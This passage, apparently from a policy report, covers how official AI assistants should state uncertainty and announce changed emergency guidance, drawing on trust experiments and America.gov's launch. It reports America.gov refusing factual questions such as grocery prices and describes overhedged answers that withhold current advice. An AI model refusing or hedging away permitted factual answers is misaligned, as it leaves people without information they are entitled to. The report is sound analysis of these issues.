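Researchers usually express such gaps in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who saw the bare figure trusted it more than the average reader of the vague sentence did, compared with 50% if the sentence had no effect. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while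 the range had no clear effect on it.

Three of the other findings matter for an assistant:

- Words such as "estimated" and "around" did not work as warnings. People who read them thought the number about as certain as people who saw it bare.
- The width of the range hardly mattered. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not clearly change, probably because they had nothing to compare it with.
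- Prior opinions did not change the reaction. People hostile to immigration trusted migration figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

In a survey of 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC site, some saw the unemployment rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not measurably fall. The readers had volunteered and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more hostile audience might respond differently.

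*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment on a more frightening subject than unemployment. Between March and May 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read that there was some uncertainty about the percentage. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.11 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.19 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.09.

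The vague sentence did much less damage here than in the earlier experiments, presumably because most people in the spring of 2020 already expected figures about the virus to be uncertain. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. Adding a range to either figure did not clearly lower trust in the number or its source. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either experiment, so an operator should not expect candour to win people over at once.

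### Stating how good the evidence is

A range expresses direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the figure itself. Early in an emergency, the larger problem is often indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence, because the figure comes from a few dozen patients or one hospital. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested statements about evidence quality in three studies with 6,489 British adults. Everyone read the latest estimate of how many of every 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 in the UK would die. Some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence behind it.

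In the third study, which compared all the versions, people who read that the quality was low trusted the figure 0.31 standard deviations less than people who read nothing about quality, and were 0.28 standard deviations less inclined to base decisions on it. Reading that the quality was high made no clear difference. A high rating raised trust only in the second study, by 0.24, when it mentioned agreement among experts. People who read that the quality "could be high or could be low" reacted much like those who read that it was low. Giving a reason for a low rating, such as a lack of data, made no clear difference.

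People who read nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much like those who read that it was high. They seem to assume that official figures rest on good evidence, so leaving out a known weakness misleads them.

This table compares each wording with a bare figure, in standard deviations:

| Wording | Study | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Estimated" or "around" | van der Bles and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |
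| Figure with a range | van der Bles and colleagues | −0.15 | No clear change |
| Figure with a range | Kerr and colleagues | −0.11 | No clear change |
| "There is some uncertainty" | van der Bles and colleagues | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| "There is some uncertainty" | Kerr and colleagues | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| "The quality of the evidence is low" | Schneider and colleagues | −0.31 | Not measured |
| "The quality of the evidence is high" | Schneider and colleagues | No clear change | Not measured |

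### When uncertainty puts people off acting

Doubt about a vaccine may do much more harm than doubt about a death rate if it leads people to skip the vaccine. Schneider and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on wearing eye protection against COVID-19. People who read that the evidence was of low quality rated eye protection as less effective, and in one experiment they were also less willing to wear it.

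Communicating uncertainty can also make people less willing to be vaccinated. In *Communication of Scientific Uncertainty about a Novel Pandemic Health Threat* (2018), Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues gave 2,701 adults in Spain one of three versions of an invented newspaper article about a new pandemic disease. The study looked at ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid options whose odds are unknown. Readers showed this aversion, apparently because the uncertainty changed how effective they thought the vaccine was and how likely and severe they thought the disease was. Presenting the uncertainty as normal did not reduce the aversion. An earlier conference paper on influenza by the same team gives its result in the title, *Communicating Ambiguity About Vaccine Effectiveness Reduces Vaccination Intentions* (2016).

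*Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues, 2021) tested five messages on about 1,500 people and found a different result. Those who read about the uncertainty worried more than those who did not, but they were just as willing to take precautions. If anything, they were slightly more willing to be vaccinated (by 0.17 standard deviations), although a comparison of all five messages found no clear difference. This time, presenting the uncertainty as normal did help, since people who read that message were not clearly more worried than the comparison group.

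The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation of why their results conflict is partly a guess. The most plausible is that people's response depends on what is uncertain. Learning that a vaccine may not work gives people a reason to skip it, but learning that scientists don't yet understand a disease may well make them take more care. Whether the disease is real probably matters too, because by the time of the COVID-19 experiment people had formed their own views of the virus, whereas the Spanish readers knew only what was in the article.

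Some of the disagreement between studies remains unexplained. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists in general, but their own test of a forecast did not find this drop in trust.

These researchers all measured people's immediate reactions. Overconfident statements do most of their damage later, when the facts turn out differently. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a trial designed to test this with statements about COVID-19 vaccines.

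### Choosing the words

If the authority has published a range, the assistant should give it along with the central figure. The operator should check that the model does not replace the range with "there is some uncertainty", since that wording reduced trust the most. If the authority has not published a range, the model must not make one up.

A range also needs some explanation, because people cannot easily judge whether it is wide. Suppose a woman of 74 asks how dangerous the virus is. The assistant could tell her that about 17 in 100 people her age who catch it need hospital care, and that the true figure could be from 10 to 34. It could add that even the lowest figure is one in ten, so the uncertainty doesn't change the advice to avoid crowds.

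Often there is no number to give, and the assistant should instead name exactly what is not yet known, such as whether people can spread an illness before they feel ill. The experiments did not test this kind of wording, but it avoids the vagueness that seems to have been the problem. A new epidemic has dozens of unknowns, and listing them all would make the advice hard to find, so the assistant should mention only those that could change the advice.

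The assistant should also give the instruction before any doubt about the hazard, as in this flood warning: "Leave now. The river may not reach your street, but if it does, it will cut off the road first." If the warning began with the chance that the street would stay dry, some people would stop reading there. The eye protection experiments suggest that when the assistant says the evidence for a measure is weak, people may also think it has a low opinion of the measure. If the authority recommends something as a precaution, the assistant should say so and explain what could go wrong without it.

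### When the speaker is a machine

None of these experiments used a chatbot to deliver the information. Listeners assume that a spokesperson who admits uncertainty is talking about the disease, but with a chatbot they may reasonably wonder whether the uncertainty is about its own answer. An official assistant should therefore make clear whether the agency or the assistant is uncertain, with wording such as "The health agency does not yet know whether masks help" or "I found two pages with different advice and can't tell which is current".

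A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as 90%. This is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. These numbers are a poor guide in an emergency, because models can give outdated answers without expressing doubt, as Llama 3.1 did about lead limits, and can report problems that don't exist, as in Kraishan's trials.

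A model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident about guidance that has just changed. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, says it is 95% sure of each, and is right 95% of the time. One morning the isolation advice changes but the assistant still uses the old version, so all 200 of that day's answers about isolation are wrong. Overall accuracy falls only to about 93%, so the assistant still looks roughly calibrated.

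The assistant should therefore take its statements of confidence from the guidance record, where an official has written them. Each entry needs three more fields: the reason for the advice, the authority's confidence in the evidence, and the main unknown. The software can insert these word for word, as it does with the advice, so that everyone gets the same wording. A model that writes each answer from scratch may call the same thing "likely" in one answer and "possible" in the next. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people already differ widely in what they understand by such words. Two neighbours comparing answers could conclude that the agency had changed its mind.

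The assistant should warn that its own answers may be unreliable only when the software has detected a specific fault, such as a failed feed or two conflicting entries. A general warning that answers may be out of date, like the one for California's AskCA, is true but doesn't help people tell a good answer from a bad one.

Some advice for human spokespeople does not suit an AI assistant. In its checklist, CDC tells them to show their distress, to say "I wish we knew more", and to ask the public to bear the risk with them. An assistant bears no risk, and people may find its distress insincere. It can still acknowledge the person's situation, for instance by saying that waiting for an answer is hard with a sick child at home. Expressions of regret should come from a named official, whom the assistant can quote.

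AI may be better than people at writing in plain language. Bittle's article on AI-written emergency alerts reports that human emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave things out. Most of their agencies do not permit generative AI, but experts believe that staff in state and local disaster offices already use it widely. A model could help these offices follow WHO's advice to avoid technical terms, if someone who knows the hazard checks the draft. It is unclear whether people will act on an alert they know AI wrote, and this may depend on whose name is on it.

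An operator can find out how its own users respond to stated confidence by randomly showing each user one of two versions of an answer. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations requires about 700 people per version, which is feasible for a service with as many users as GOV.UK Chat. Asking people what the advice was and what they intend to do would be better than asking how much they trust it. A separate test could include some wrong answers, to see whether a statement of doubt makes people check them, but it would have to use paid volunteers because giving the public wrong answers would be unacceptable.

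### Answering "Do I need a mask?"

In the example of the invented respiratory illness, the guidance of 3 March does not advise masks. Suppose the health agency based its mask advice on its first 40 patients, all in one city, 36 of whom had been close to somebody who was visibly ill. It cannot explain the other four. On 5 March somebody asks the official assistant, "Do I need a mask?" The answer can be put together like this:

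| Part | What the person reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action, date and place | "As of 5 March, the national health agency does not advise the public anywhere in the country to wear masks. If you feel ill, stay at home for 5 days." | The advice in the record, word for word |
| Reason | "Of the first 40 patients, 36 had been close to somebody who was visibly ill." | The reason field |
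| Confidence | "The agency has low confidence in this evidence, because there are few patients and all are in one city." | The confidence field |
| Unknown | "It does not yet know whether people can spread the illness before they feel ill. If they can, it may start to advise masks." | The main unknown |
| Next update | "It will review this advice by 17 March and may change it sooner." | The expiry date |

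The answer is a little over 100 words, and the first two sentences are enough for a reader who stops there. It includes the isolation advice because "no mask" alone gives the person nothing to do. For a text message, the assistant could send only the first and last parts, with a link to the rest.

The answer mentions only one unknown because only that one could change the advice. It also links that unknown to a possible change, so someone who reads on 9 March that the agency now advises masks indoors will have some idea why. The date of the next review comes from the record, and the assistant should never promise an earlier one.

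An overconfident assistant might have answered: "No. Masks do not protect the public from this illness, which spreads only from people who are visibly ill. There is no need to worry." This answer is shorter and more comforting, and nobody would have complained about it for four days. But it turns the agency's decision not to advise masks into a claim that they don't work, as the US Surgeon General did in February 2020. It also treats a pattern in 40 patients as a rule about the disease. It has no date, so a copy would look as valid on 10 March as it did on 5 March.

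An assistant that hedged too much might have answered: "There is some uncertainty about how this illness spreads, and the evidence is still developing. Masks may or may not be helpful, depending on the circumstances. Guidance may change. Please consult official sources or a health professional." Nothing in this answer is false, but it leaves out the advice the agency had for 5 March. It opens with the kind of vague sentence that lowered people's trust in the experiments, then refers the person to official sources, although the assistant is one. Developers may prefer such an answer because nobody can prove it wrong, so an operator that scores only accuracy will tend to get an assistant that writes this way.

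Some people will want more protection than the agency recommends. Following CDC's checklist, the agency could approve a sentence telling them that they may wear a mask, and perhaps asking them to leave surgical masks for hospitals if supplies are short. The agency has to make that decision and put it in the record, because a model that adds its own "better safe than sorry" changes the guidance. The entry covers only the general public, and somebody nursing a sick parent has a much higher risk of infection. If the record has no entry for carers, the assistant should tell them that the general advice may not apply and give them the agency's telephone number.

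## Telling people that the guidance has changed

When an authority revises its advice, an official assistant can switch to the new version within seconds, but people who read the old version may keep following it. If one of them returns with another question, the assistant has to decide whether to mention that the advice has changed. Experiments suggest that pointing out a change makes people think somewhat less of the authority, and that explaining why advice changes can partly reverse this effect.

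### What it costs to point out a change

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments run in late 2020. In the first, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about COVID-19, on masks, distancing, spread by children and spread by people without symptoms. One group's passages stressed that findings and advice had stayed the same, and the other group's stressed that they had changed. In the American mask passage, for example, one group read that "months ago" officials had advised people to wear non-medical masks, and the other read that officials had advised against it. Both versions were defensible because officials had reversed their advice on masks in April 2020.

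People who read about changes rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who read about consistency. They also rated the authorities' trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Among Canadians, willingness to install a contact-tracing app was 2.41 on a five-point scale after reading about changes and 3.16 after reading about consistency. Americans showed no such difference. Intentions to be vaccinated did not clearly differ either, but more than 80% of participants already expected to get the vaccine.

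Nobody in the experiment read neutral passages, so the results can't show whether hearing about change lowered the ratings or hearing about consistency raised them. Mentioning a change may therefore lower ratings by less than these figures.

A change in guidance can also make people respond less to later information. *When guidance changes* (Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,900 Americans saw the latest CDC projection of coronavirus deaths in early April 2020. A randomly chosen group also read examples of President Trump playing down the threat earlier, while a comparison group read neutral statements about the virus. Both groups then read statements in which Trump acknowledged the danger. People reminded of his earlier position revised their own estimates of the death toll less in response to the projection, and reported lower trust in the government.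 Part of the participants' pay depended on their answers, so they had some reason to take the estimates seriously.

Gretton and colleagues point out that the contradiction may not be the only cause of this, because Trump's early statements may also have clashed with what people already believed about the virus. It is also unclear how far the result applies to less divisive speakers. But the projection came from the CDC and the earlier statements came from the President, so an agency can evidently lose influence because someone else in government changed position.

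Lyons, Merola and Reifler got more encouraging results in *Shifting medical guidelines*, which tested a complete reversal of familiar advice. In November 2018, 1,263 people in the UK read either the usual instruction to finish a course of antibiotics or new advice to stop on feeling better. On a scale from 0 to 100, the new advice moved people's beliefs by 16 points and their intentions by 19, and neither doctors nor medical researchers lost credibility. However, people's intention to follow researchers' guidelines on other subjects fell by 6 points. Lyons and colleagues expect more resistance on contentious subjects such as vaccine schedules.

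### Whether forewarning helps

The second experiment by Gretton and colleagues tested forewarning on 1,399 Americans. Before reading similar passages about COVID-19, some of them read a 98-word message saying that better evidence may later replace the best now available. It asked them to imagine being a public health authority, and said that such an authority would have to change its recommendations to keep following the best science.

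| Average rating | No forewarning, advice consistent | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarning, advice consistent | Forewarning, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' expertise (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Authorities' trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to be vaccinated (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Without forewarning, reading about changes lowered all three ratings. With it, people who read about changes gave much the same ratings as people who read about consistency. Forewarning closed this gap partly by lowering the ratings of people who read about consistency, so Gretton and colleagues' conclusion that it eliminated the harm overstates its benefit. On expertise, ratings from people who read about consistency were 0.29 points lower with forewarning, while ratings from people who read about changes were only 0.18 points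 higher. On trustworthiness, the gain was larger than the loss (0.28 points compared with 0.19).

An operator should therefore attach a general warning only to advice that the authority expects to revise. Most official advice doesn't change from week to week, and adding the warning to every answer could make the authority look less expert for no benefit.

The message helped even though most participants already knew that COVID-19 advice had changed, which suggests that an explanation can still be useful after the change, for instance in the answer that announces it. But the message came from researchers, and Gretton and colleagues note that people might dismiss the same words as an excuse if they came from the agency that had changed its advice. Participants also read the message as a comprehension task, and someone with a sick child will not study 98 words about the scientific process as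 closely.

A brief caveat may have no effect. Lyons and colleagues added one to some of their antibiotic messages, saying that medical evidence and guidance may change, and it made no difference to any of their measures. Readers seem to have barely noticed the caveat, since it also failed a check of whether they had registered it.

The explanation must also be true. The 98-word message attributes changes in advice to better science. That would have been only partly true of the 2020 mask reversal, because a shortage had helped shape the earlier advice. An operator therefore can't reuse one standard explanation for every change.

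#### Being open about uncertainty from the start

An authority can also prepare people for a change by stating its uncertainty in the original advice. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 adults in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. They ran the study in November 2020, before the real effectiveness figures were widely known. One group read that the vaccine was "60% effective", would significantly reduce infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other read that it was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then imagined looking up the research a week later and finding that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

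Right after the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. The new figure lowered trust and willingness in both groups, but both measures fell 0.34 standard deviations further in the group that had read the certain announcement (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56 for each). By the end, that group clearly trusted the representative less. It was also slightly less willing to be vaccinated, but that final difference could be due to chance.

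The careful announcement was also wrong, because 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%, but people forgave it more readily. Giving a range is not always enough. The US forecast of H1N1 vaccine supplies in 2009 was also a range that turned out wrong, and it damaged the government's credibility. One difference is that the imaginary representative explained why the figure was imprecise. The trial changed the range, the explanation and the tone together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

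Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that the week's delay was imaginary. In real life, people may have forgotten the first figure by the time they hear the second, or already been vaccinated because of it. The correction also came from independent research, so the trial shows what happens when somebody else contradicts an official, and an authority that announces its own revision might do better.

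Being open early about weak evidence does not make everyone more willing to accept a change in advice. In *Randomized controlled trial*, Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022) advised 596 Americans not to sanitise their mobile phones every day, and then reversed the advice. Half of them had also learned from the first message that the study behind it had tested only landline phones. Among people who had not been inclined to sanitise their phones, 66.8% of those who knew about this weakness said they were likely to accept the new advice, compared with 55% of the rest. Among people who had been inclined to sanitise them, the figures were 82.1% and 93.4%, though that difference might be due to chance. The first group made up about three-quarters of the sample, so overall about 71% of people who knew of the weakness were likely to accept the new advice, compared with 65% of the others.

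People who knew about the landlines were also less willing to accept the first advice. That was a sensible reaction to a poor study, but the same reluctance would be a real problem if the first advice were right and never changed.

### What it costs to stay quiet

An authority might therefore be tempted to change its advice as rarely and quietly as possible, as weather forecasters are. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a storm in western Washington State in October 2016. On Wednesday, forecasters warned of destructive winds for Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast because they wanted to stay consistent. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

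Burgeno and Joslyn compared how much people's trust in a forecast falls when it changes and when it turns out to be wrong. They had 363 students advise imaginary schools on whether to close for snow, using Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday. Trust fell by 0.24 standard deviations when the forecast changed between the two days, and by 0.79 when it turned out to be wrong. In a later experiment with 398 students and more realistic forecasts, changes raised trust, perhaps because they alerted people to the uncertainty (Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*). People may be less tolerant of changes in health advice than in weather forecasts, which they expect to change. The students were also rating the forecasts, not the people who made them.

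Interviews during COVID-19 suggest that failing to explain why guidance has changed does harm of its own. One participant in *Canadian public perceptions and experiences with information during the COVID-19 pandemic* complained that officials had first discouraged masks and then encouraged them with "no explanation". *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing. People who already disliked the vaccines may have been looking for something to blame, but leaving information out evidently did not persuade them.

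It is also uncertain how much a small drop in trust affects what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment that produced a gap of 0.47 standard deviations in trust in science between two groups. The researchers found no evidence that trust changed people's intentions to protect their health, but intentions did shift in some of the other experiments.

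On this evidence, mentioning a change does real but small harm, amounting to less than half a point on a seven-point scale among paid volunteers, many of whom already knew about the changes. None of the experiments measured the harm of leaving people on old advice, which could be much larger in an epidemic because somebody who stops isolating too early can infect others. Hiding a change is also dishonest, and people may find out, as they did when WHO reworded its description of a pandemic. An assistant should therefore never conceal a change, but it need not describe every change to everyone.

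### When to mention the earlier version

The assistant should mention the earlier advice if any of the following applies:

- the user cites it, for example by asking "isn't it 5 days?";
- the user has acted on it;
- the user could be harmed by it, for example because they fell ill before the change and may still be counting to five.

Otherwise, the assistant can give only the current advice, as long as it includes the date the advice took effect and a link to a list of changes, so that the change isn't hidden. A healthy person asking for the first time has little use for an outdated number and might remember it instead of the current one.

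The third condition is hard to apply because the assistant often does not know what a user has read. It can ask when the user first felt ill, and the software can compare that date with the date of the change. In the invented illness example, someone who fell ill on 8 March, the last full day of the old advice, would go out again on 13 March under the old rule and on 18 March under the new one. So until 18 March, the assistant should tell anyone who fell ill before the change that 5 days is no longer enough. The official who writes the new entry can put this date in the guidance record's "mention the change until" field.

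The same conditions apply when an authority relaxes its advice. Someone who does not hear about the change may lose a week's pay by isolating longer than necessary. Gretton and colleagues tested only changes towards more caution, so their study does not show whether people would resent a relaxation less than a tightening.

When the assistant does mention a change, it should still give the current advice first, then the old advice and when it ended. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* recommends explaining the evidence behind a revision, what people should now do differently, and what would lead to another revision. These are recommendations rather than trial findings, but they cover what the Canadian participant found missing.

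The assistant should not call the old advice a mistake if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. But if the assistant gave the old advice after the guidance changed, that was an error, and the assistant should correct it instead of explaining that the science evolved.

### Two answers on 10 March

Suppose that by 9 March the health agency has learned that some patients can infect others for up to 9 days, and that people can spread the illness the day before they feel ill. The agency decides that the new 10-day isolation period also covers people who are already ill, and that it starts from the day they fell ill.

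On 10 March, two people ask the official assistant how long they should isolate. The first is well and has never used the assistant before. The second fell ill on 4 March, and the assistant told her that day to isolate for 5 days.

| Part | New user | User told on 4 March to isolate for 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "As of 10 March, the national health agency advises everyone in the country to isolate for 10 days if ill, and to wear a mask indoors." | "Please stay at home through 13 March. You can go out again on the 14th. The national health agency now advises 10 days of isolation, counted from the day you fell ill." |
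| The change | "This advice took effect on 9 March." (with a link to the list of changes) | "On 4 March this service told you to isolate for 5 days, which was the agency's advice then. The agency changed it on 9 March." |
| Reason | "Some patients can infect others for up to 9 days, and people can pass on the illness the day before they feel ill." | "The agency has since learned that some patients can infect others for up to 9 days." |
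| What to do differently | Nothing, because this user has no earlier advice to correct | "If you have already gone out, you were following the advice you had. Please go home now. The agency also now advises wearing a mask indoors." |
| Next update | "The agency will review this advice by 23 March and may change it sooner." | The same |

The second user's 5 days ended on 8 March, so she may have returned to work on the 9th. If the assistant only told her to isolate for 10 days, she might think the new rule did not apply to her because she had already finished. She might also start counting again from the 10th and stay at home six days longer than necessary. Giving her the date her isolation ends prevents both mistakes. The software should calculate this date, because a language model might miscount.

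She may also want to know whether to warn her colleagues. If the record has no advice on that, the assistant should say so and give her the agency's phone number.

If the earlier conversation is still in the chat, the model's input will include its own statement about 5 days. The software should mark that message as replaced on 9 March, since models handle old advice much better when they are given the date it stopped applying.

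Someone who asked about masks on 5 March has already read what might change the advice, so on 10 March the assistant can build on that by saying, "The agency now knows that people can spread the illness before they feel ill, so it advises wearing a mask indoors." None of the experiments tested forewarning this specific, so an operator should test it against a general explanation before relying on it.

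### Notifying earlier users

The woman who fell ill on 4 March learned about the change only because she asked again. Other people who read the old advice may think they already know the answer. The operator can try to reach these people in three ways, which differ mainly in how much it has to know about each person.

| Method | What the operator must keep | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send a notice to everyone who has the app | Nothing about what anyone asked | Interrupts many people who never saw the old advice |
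| Let people leave a phone number or email address for updates on a topic | A list of contacts and topics | The list may reveal who is ill |
| Let each phone remember which advice it has displayed | Nothing about what anyone asked | Misses people who used a website, a text message or a shared computer |

Notifying everyone makes sense when everyone needs the advice now, such as advice to wear a mask indoors. If isolation advice changes, a notice to everyone would mostly reach people who are well and not yet affected by the reversal.

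A contact list is more precise but creates a serious privacy risk. A list of people who asked how long to isolate is close to a list of people who are ill. A leak could expose them to their employers or neighbours, and another part of government might want to use the list for other purposes. People who fear this, including migrants without papers and others with good reason to avoid officials, may stop asking the assistant for guidance, which would make the epidemic harder to control.

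It is therefore better to keep the information on the user's phone where possible. When the assistant displays the first entry, RESP-1, the app stores that identifier and the date. On 9 March the operator sends every phone the same brief signal that RESP-2 has replaced RESP-1. Each app displays a notice only if it has stored RESP-1, so the operator does not have to know who asked. This protects people only if the operator does not also keep chat logs that identify them.

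A voluntary contact list may still be worthwhile for people who do not use an app. The operator should store only each person's contact details and language, the identifier of the advice they received, and a deletion date, but not the question they asked. For isolation advice, keeping these records for two weeks is long enough. The woman who fell ill on 4 March would have no use for a notice about her isolation after the 14th. A public announcement is better for changes to mask advice, which stays relevant for as long as the illness is spreading and would require the operator to keep contacts for months.

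The wording of a notice also affects privacy, because other people can read notices on a locked phone. "Advice you read on 4 March has changed. Open the app to see the new advice" does not reveal that the owner is ill, but it is less urgent than "You need to isolate for 10 days", so some people will ignore it. A flood or fire notice should give the instruction outright, because living near a river is not sensitive information. Fraudsters are likely to imitate any official notice, and the operator can make this harder by never asking for personal details in a notice and by telling people to open the app themselves instead of following a link.

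The official who publishes a new entry should request a notice only if the change affects what earlier readers should do now, because people who receive too many notices will turn them off.

Even a well-designed system will miss everyone who heard the old advice from a friend. The operator can reach some of them by adding a sentence to the new advice: "If you told anyone to isolate for 5 days, please tell them it is now 10."

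## Answering when official sources disagree or are disputed

An assistant can explain a change fairly easily when an authority replaces its own advice, but in many emergencies two authorities disagree, or one keeps to advice that most specialists reject. A record of each authority's responsibilities settles some of these conflicts. Resolving the rest depends on how far a government will let its own assistant contradict it. This problem arose with America.gov, the US government's assistant, on the day it opened.

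### America.gov's first two days

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 and signed an executive order to set it up. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration runs the site and the White House's National Design Studio built it. Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok write the answers from about 29,000 official sources and link to the pages they used. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) says people can ask about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, including by voice, and can upload a PDF. The site only gives information for now, but applications for services such as Medicare are to follow in 2027.

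America.gov promised "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies run by the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Limiting answers to official sources therefore does not guarantee that they are correct.

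America.gov answers only from official pages, so it can check a politician's claim against an agency's records but can't check the agency against sources outside government. Someone who asks whether the CDC's advice is right will probably get the same advice again. Two descriptions of AI's role in medical advice therefore don't fit America.gov well. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice". The bioethicist Zeke Emanuel objected that AI gives people medical expertise, because it compiles the medical literature (Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*).

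America.gov contradicted the President on the day it launched. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert asked it about the 2020 election for *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), and it answered that official sources did not show fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. Before Trump had finished speaking at the launch, the site was refusing "political questions". Three other outlets covered what happened next, in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Popular Information, a commentary newsletter, 2026), *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), for which Lotz compared answers with colleagues around the country, and *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

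| When | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down? | Answered: official prices had not fallen sharply | Popular Information |
| 29 September, during the launch | Who won the 2020 election? | Refused, after answering earlier | Kinnard and colleagues |
| 29 September, afternoon | Have grocery prices come down? | Refused | Popular Information |
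| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answered | Popular Information |
| 30 September, morning | Who won the 2020 election? | Refused for some users, answered for others | Lotz |
| 30 September | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refused, after answering the day before | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | Answered: no | The Straits Times |
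| 30 September, afternoon | Who won the 2020 election? | Answered | Lotz |

None of these questions concerned an emergency, but the problem with the one about grocery prices could also arise in an emergency. That question was about a published statistic, and it was political only because the President had made claims on the subject. Politicians also make claims about epidemics and storms, so an assistant following the same rule might stop answering questions about masks as soon as a minister disputes the mask advice.

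### Four kinds of conflict

Rules that differ from place to place often don't conflict, because each applies only in its own area. When New York, New Jersey and Maine imposed stricter Ebola quarantines than the CDC recommended, a traveller in New Jersey had to follow New Jersey's rule. The assistant should ask where the person is and give the rule for that place, or both rules if the person lives in one county and works in another.

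Official advice also differs between countries, so an assistant run by WHO should give WHO's advice and add that national rules may be stricter. A national assistant may lack information from local government. America.gov, for example, is built around federal information, but American counties order evacuations. Unless the assistant has access to those orders, it should treat them as unchecked and tell people so.

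When an agency contradicts itself, the cause is usually a page it forgot to update, and the guidance record shows which version is current. If both versions are current, the assistant should tell the user that the agency's pages conflict.

Sometimes an official source deliberately contradicts itself. In November 2025 the CDC changed a web page to assert that vaccines may cause autism, which KFF Health News calls false. The page kept its heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts*, a note explained that the CDC had kept the phrase only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy.

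Retrieval software could easily make this worse. If it kept parent headings attached to each section, as GOV.UK Chat does, it would attach the heading's denial to every passage on the CDC's page that disputes that denial, and it might lose the note that explains the contradiction. A model could then give either answer and cite the same page. Better software would not fix this, because the agency has to decide which answer it means.

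An assistant should treat guidance as overruled only if the official overruling it has the legal power to do so and has used it. A speech does not change guidance. In August 2026, Trump claimed that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. Popular Information reports that America.gov, using CDC material, answered that there was no such requirement and that the CDC gives clinicians guidance. That answer was right because the President was describing a policy, not changing one. If he had lawfully changed it, the assistant should have given the new rule and named who made it.

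The legal position is not always so clear. Trump signed an order in 2025 to rebrand the Department of Defense as the Department of War, but America.gov still used the old name on the day it launched. Whichever name is correct, the discrepancy is unlikely to hurt anyone, but if the assistant missed an order that moved responsibility for evacuations to another office, it could send people to officials who no longer had the power to help them.

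When most outside experts reject official advice, a guidance record cannot resolve the conflict, because it may correctly show whose advice is in force without settling whether that advice is right. WHO's position on airborne spread of COVID-19 in 2020 came close to this situation. American vaccine advice in 2026 is a harder case, because other parts of government have joined the dispute.

### American vaccine advice in 2026

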